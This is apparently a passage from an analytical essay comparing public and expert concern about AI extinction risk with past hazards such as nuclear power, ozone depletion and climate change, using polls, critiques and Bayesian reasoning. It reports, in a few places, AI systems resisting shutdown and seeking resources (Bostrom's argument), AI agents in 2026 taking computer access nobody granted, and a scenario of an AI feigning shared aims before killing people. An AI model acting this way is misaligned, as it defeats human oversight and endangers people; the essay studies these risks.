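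### Parties and companies

The clearest change since 2023 is in the political divide over AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals used to be slightly less concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity and are now 17 points more concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

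This partisan division is recent. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in AI companies. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) notes that in late 2024 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest. Democrats have become more worried while a Republican administration has been in charge of AI policy. Political cues influence opinion about climate change and may explain this shift too, but nobody has yet tested that explanation for AI.

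Most Americans distrust AI companies, and experts distrust them nearly as much as the public does. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In the Bentley–Gallup poll, only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In May, 78 percent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71 percent also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. In Pew's survey, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of experts lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, one of the smallest gaps Pew found.

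Most Americans evidently distrust AI executives and also worry about human survival. Distrust may lead some people to dismiss the executives' warnings as advertising, but it may make others worry more because they do not trust the people in charge. The polls cannot distinguish these effects because none of them compared the same warning from a company and from an independent source.

### Priority and action

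Polls have found that Americans consider nuclear war a more likely cause of human extinction than AI. In 2023, 44 percent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said so of nuclear weapons. In another American survey that year, 42 percent chose nuclear war as the single most likely cause of extinction and 4 percent chose AI. Nuclear war led again in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey in which 55 percent included it among up to three choices. When The Argument, an American magazine, discussed its own polling, one participant feared that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

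Public support for halting AI development depends on the alternatives a survey offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options in September 2026, only 30 percent chose to stop development until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow it down. Independent safety standards were more popular than either, with 86 percent in favor even if they slowed development, although respondents gave up nothing by favoring them.

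In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it got worse. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same share as among Americans in general. Continuing to use a chatbot is not good evidence that someone is calm about extinction, because one person quitting would not change the risk. Votes and letters to legislators would be better evidence, but the polls did not measure them.

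Experts' actions are mixed evidence of how alarmed they are. The employees who resigned gave up well-paid jobs, and those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took some risk with theirs. The executives who signed the 2023 statement kept building more powerful systems. They may believe that less careful rivals would build them anyway, or they may be less alarmed than their signatures suggest.

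## Whether AI risk resembles these hazards or nuclear power and chemicals

Some AI executives keep building a product that they warn could kill everyone. No executives did this during the long fights over nuclear power and industrial chemicals. The companies in those fights said their products were safe, most specialists thought the danger was small, and much of the public was frightened.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear rise in cancer nearby, but opposition to nuclear power grew. In 1978, families began to leave Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood on a chemical company's old waste dump. People could not see either hazard and had not chosen it, but they could name the company responsible.

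*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that attitudes and moral values shape people's fear of nuclear waste more than knowledge does. Similarly, in a 2007 study, 375 lay people saw more risk in nanotechnology than 46 experts did, and differences in knowledge did not fully explain the gap.

| | Nuclear power and chemicals | Ozone, radon, climate, pandemics, drug resistance | Catastrophic AI risk |
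|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gap | Public more alarmed | Experts more alarmed about radon and, later, climate; no steady gap for ozone | Depends on the question and the experts |
| Dread and novelty | High on both for nuclear power | Mostly low dread, except in a pandemic | Probably high on both |
| Delay | Sudden accidents, slow cancers | Decades, except for pandemics | Disputed: a few years, decades or never |
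| Visibility of victims | High in accidents, low for cancers | Low, except in a pandemic | No victims yet |
| Who raises the alarm | Residents, campaigners, some scientists | Scientists and health officials | AI researchers, campaigners, company heads |
| Producers' stance | Reassuring | CFC and oil companies stressed doubt; radon has no producer | Split |
| Agreement among experts | Broad on nuclear power, weaker on chemicals | Strong now, often weak at first | Weak |
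| Measurement or forecast | Accident records; estimates for low doses | Forecasts first for ozone and climate, then measurements | Forecasts, plus misbehavior in tests |
| Substitute | Other power sources; many other chemicals | Cheap for spray cans, costly for fossil fuels, scarce for antibiotics | Narrower or slower AI, at a disputed cost |

Like nuclear power, AI is new, inspires dread and has an identifiable industry behind it. Like ozone depletion and climate change, it alarmed specialists early, and concern about it relies on forecasts. Counting these similarities would not show which hazards AI resembles more, because some attributes matter more than others and the middle column combines hazards as different as radon and influenza. People who compare AI with earlier hazards mostly disagree about which attributes to count.

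### Danger in the mechanism

Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs based on chlorine chemistry, before anyone had observed ozone loss. The best argument for grouping AI with ozone depletion and climate change is that specialists have again identified the danger from how the technology works, before any disaster.

Nick Bostrom set out the core of that mechanism in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if a system keeps running, acquires money and computing power, and prevents people from changing the aim. A system with a harmless-sounding aim would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it bore people no malice. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good results. This shapes what a system does, but developers can't choose its aims directly or check them reliably. If such a system were also far more capable than people, people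 might be unable to stop it.

Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that AI and climate change are also alike in lacking political will more than technical solutions. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who once expected the AI problem to need a deep new insight but no longer thinks so. If that is right, AI looks more like climate change than like ozone depletion, where a cheap alternative propellant was already available.

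Chemists could measure how fast chlorine reacts with ozone and calculate how much ozone would be lost. Their estimates varied between 2 and 16 percent over time, and new measurements could correct them. Bostrom's argument contains no such quantity. Nobody can yet say how strongly a trained system will pursue an aim, or how capable it must be before people lose control of it. The AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 showed that systems will sometimes take access nobody gave them, which supports only one step of the argument.

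A prediction based on a plausible mechanism can also be wrong about the quantities involved. Carl Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's oil fires could harm Asian harvests, but the smoke stayed too low to do so.

### Dread and calm specialists

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the fear of AI to the fear of nuclear war. Films made after 1945, such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and *Godzilla*, portrayed uncontrolled science as a threat to humanity, and CSIS argues that this theme still shapes thinking in unhelpful ways. It also blames the fear on a loss of faith in democratic societies' ability to manage change, after the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and failed wars in the Middle East.

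In surveys about AI in general, most specialists are calmer than the public, which fits this account. Brauner's team notes that people tend to think useful technologies are safe and risky ones are not much use, which may contribute to the difference. An expert who expects large benefits from AI may therefore underrate its dangers, and a layperson who expects few benefits may overrate them, even if neither knows more about the dangers than the other.

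The risk of extinction from AI does not closely resemble the risk from nuclear power. AI specialists' typical estimates of extinction risk are at least as high as the public's, and specialists did much to spread the fear, whereas most engineers in the nuclear controversy tried to reassure people. Brauner and colleagues cite an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can amplify public fear of existential risks, and that this fear may come more from expert discussion than from actual incidents.

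It is also unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people less worried about it. One study in Brauner's review found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, while another found that computer science students saw less risk than the general public did.

Some people alarmed by AI instead treat the nuclear industry as a model to copy. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases of the most advanced models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also thinks AI companies could learn from the nuclear industry.

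Nuclear reactors have killed few people partly because engineers and regulators spent decades making them safer, often under public pressure. Their record therefore does not show how safe they would have been if everyone had been as calm as the experts. Accounts of the public's excessive fear of nuclear power often overlook this.

### Extrapolation and failed alarms

Other critics liken warnings about AI to famine forecasts. In *The Doom Franchise*, a post for his graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) compares people who expect AI to kill everyone with Ehrlich, whose calculations in *The Population Bomb* were rough. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* added World3, a computer simulation of population, industry and resources, and Recht thinks its charts gave similar fears an illusion of objectivity. Any exponential curve looks alarming if extended far enough, and Recht sees the same extrapolation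 in forecasts about ever more intelligent machines.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller treats older warnings about war as precursors of present fears. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but armies hardly used chemical weapons in the Second World War. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. These are weak examples of false alarms, however, because fear of retaliation probably helped prevent both gas attacks and nuclear war.

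The psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes a more recent forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one ending has an AI that appears to share human aims, cures most diseases and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was only weeks away. This is a little unfair, since they meant the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, not for extinction. Pinker does acknowledge that their median dates were later.

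Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more careful critique that does not depend on old failures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask what could justify an estimate such as 5 percent. It could be based on a reliable theory or on a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. Researchers have both for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for AI, so they regard any figure as a guess.

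A forecaster's record on other subjects cannot rescue the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor of $\varepsilon$ = 1 percent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Because the two differ only on rare events, their average scores are almost identical. With a common scoring rule, the number of forecasts it would take to tell them apart is roughly

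$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{4}} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

With another common rule it is about a trillion.

The lack of a reference class is a strong objection to treating the published estimates as measurements, but it does not show that the risk is low, because it applies as much to a forecast of 0.4 percent as to one of 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about AI. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate species.

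Ehrlich, however, was wrong about the consequences of population growth, not the growth itself. People can likewise expect rapid progress in AI and still doubt that it will end in extinction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is skeptical but separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He thinks people who expect superintelligence soon shouldn't be dismissed as charlatans, because they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

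### No earlier case fits

The choice of past cases can determine the answer. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried different classes of past cases and different ways of combining them, and got starting estimates for human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff still concluded that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched and that most classes do not support a probability of doom above one half.

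Narayanan and Kapoor are more skeptical of using reference classes to estimate AI risk. People have tried extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

The essay *warning shots a theory* also objects to the usual comparisons, because a single AI incident could kill everyone, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. With other hazards, politicians could mostly wait for a disaster before acting, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. The essay suggests that the best comparison is nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, because governments quickly saw how dangerous the weapons were. It may be too pessimistic about getting a warning first, since several minor incidents caused by AI agents in 2026 led some employees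 and executives to call for a slowdown.

Unusually, some of the leading developers of AI are among those warning about its risks. Whether this makes the warnings more credible depends on the developers' reasons for giving them.

### Companies that warn about their own products

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that other industries copied this tactic, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. AI executives, by contrast, talk freely about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril thinks they do so to distract politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control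 what they have made.

He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 but did not pause their own work. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but some European governments also wanted a weaker law to help AI companies at home.

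By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had more to gain from raising the alarm about AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points to their expected stock market listings, the midterm elections and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

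In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains more broadly that journalists assume the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone, and so let the industry set the terms of the debate. The complaint has some force, because someone can be expert at training a model but not at predicting what societies will do with it.

The best defense of the warnings is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a post by one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel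 Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions too.

Alexander overstates part of his case when he counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, since Hinton had spent a decade at Google. But Hinton gave most of his warnings after he left, and Alexander's larger point is still right, because so many people are unlikely to have given up so much money over fears they had invented.

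A company's warning is evidence of danger only if the company would be less likely to give it when there was no real danger. By that test, some actions by AI companies and their employees are stronger evidence than others. Signing a one-sentence statement requires almost no sacrifice. Asking for regulation is ambiguous, because a leading company may cope with the rules better than its smaller rivals. Pausing training delays a company's work and costs it money, though a short pause can also be good publicity. Employees who resign and lose their shares have the least to gain from a false warning.

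The companies' approach is also hard to explain if they want favorable rules. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so predicting catastrophe was a poor way to win favors from his administration. The industry doesn't agree on what to ask for, either. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown while the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, wanted development to go as fast as possible.

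Some critics find the warnings hard to believe because the companies keep developing AI. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the point in its title. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observes that nobody seems willing to slow the race. This weakens the warnings somewhat, since anyone who fully believed them would have a strong reason to stop.

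The warnings of Amodei and the employees who resigned are probably sincere, but their sincerity is weaker evidence of the danger than it might seem. People who already thought AI could become powerful enough to end humanity had an unusually strong reason to start or join an AI company. Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he did not invent the danger to sell a product, but also that he did not discover it by building one. His warning partly repeats the argument that Bostrom and others were making at the time, so it is not fully independent confirmation from inside the industry.

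Self-interest does not make a warning false. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. If a company would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety.

### What the gap shows about the risk

The same reasoning applies to expert alarm in general. Let $H$ mean that a hazard is real and $A$ that experts are alarmed about it. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the odds that the hazard is real once the alarm is known:

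$$\frac{P(H \mid A)}{P(\text{not } H \mid A)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the alarm is if the hazard is real than if it is not. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new hazard has a 10 percent chance of being real before anyone hears from the experts, which is odds of 1 to 9. If experts are four times likelier to be alarmed about a real hazard, the odds become 4 to 9, and the probability is

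$$\frac{4}{4 + 9} \approx 31\%$$

If the experts are divided, their alarm is weaker evidence, because some specialists will worry about almost any new technology. With a ratio of 1.5, the probability is only

$$\frac{1.5}{1.5 + 9} \approx 14\%$$

Catastrophic AI risk is closer to the second case because experts on it disagree widely, but nobody knows the true ratio or the right starting probability.

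Adding more experts strengthens the evidence only if they judge independently. Ten independent experts with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58, raising the invented probability from 10 to 87 percent. If all ten had been persuaded by the same book, the combined ratio would still be close to 1.5. A long list of signatures on a statement about AI is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests, especially when the signers work in the same few places.

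The calculation uses only the experts' alarm. Whether the public is more or less alarmed than the experts matters only if the public's reaction is itself evidence of danger. Vivid images and recent disasters frighten people, but they are a poor guide to how many people a new hazard will kill. If the public would be equally calm about a real slow hazard and an imaginary one, its calm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimated risk. In that case, experts being more alarmed than the public is no better evidence of danger than the experts' alarm alone.

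Cases where specialists were more alarmed than the public look like better evidence than they are because of how people choose examples. Radon, climate change, pandemics and antimicrobial resistance are famous cases because the warnings were largely right. When the public ignores a warning from specialists and nothing happens, hardly anyone writes a history of it.

Suppose specialists give 100 warnings that the public ignores, and 20 are about real hazards. Writers remember 15 of those 20, but only 4 of the 80 mistaken ones. A reader who relied on these 19 cases would conclude that ignored specialists are right 79 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

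Experts who were more alarmed than the public have sometimes been wrong. The public was calmer than specialists about swine flu in 1976, and calmer than the gloomiest forecasters about the millennium bug. Both cases belong in the same reference class as radon, which also worried experts more than the public.

Lists of exaggerated public fears have the opposite bias, because they tend to omit cases where the public was right. In the 1950s, fishing families in Minamata, Japan, suspected that waste from a chemical factory was causing a disease that crippled and killed their neighbors. The company denied it and some scientists proposed other causes, but the disease turned out to be poisoning from mercury in the factory's waste.
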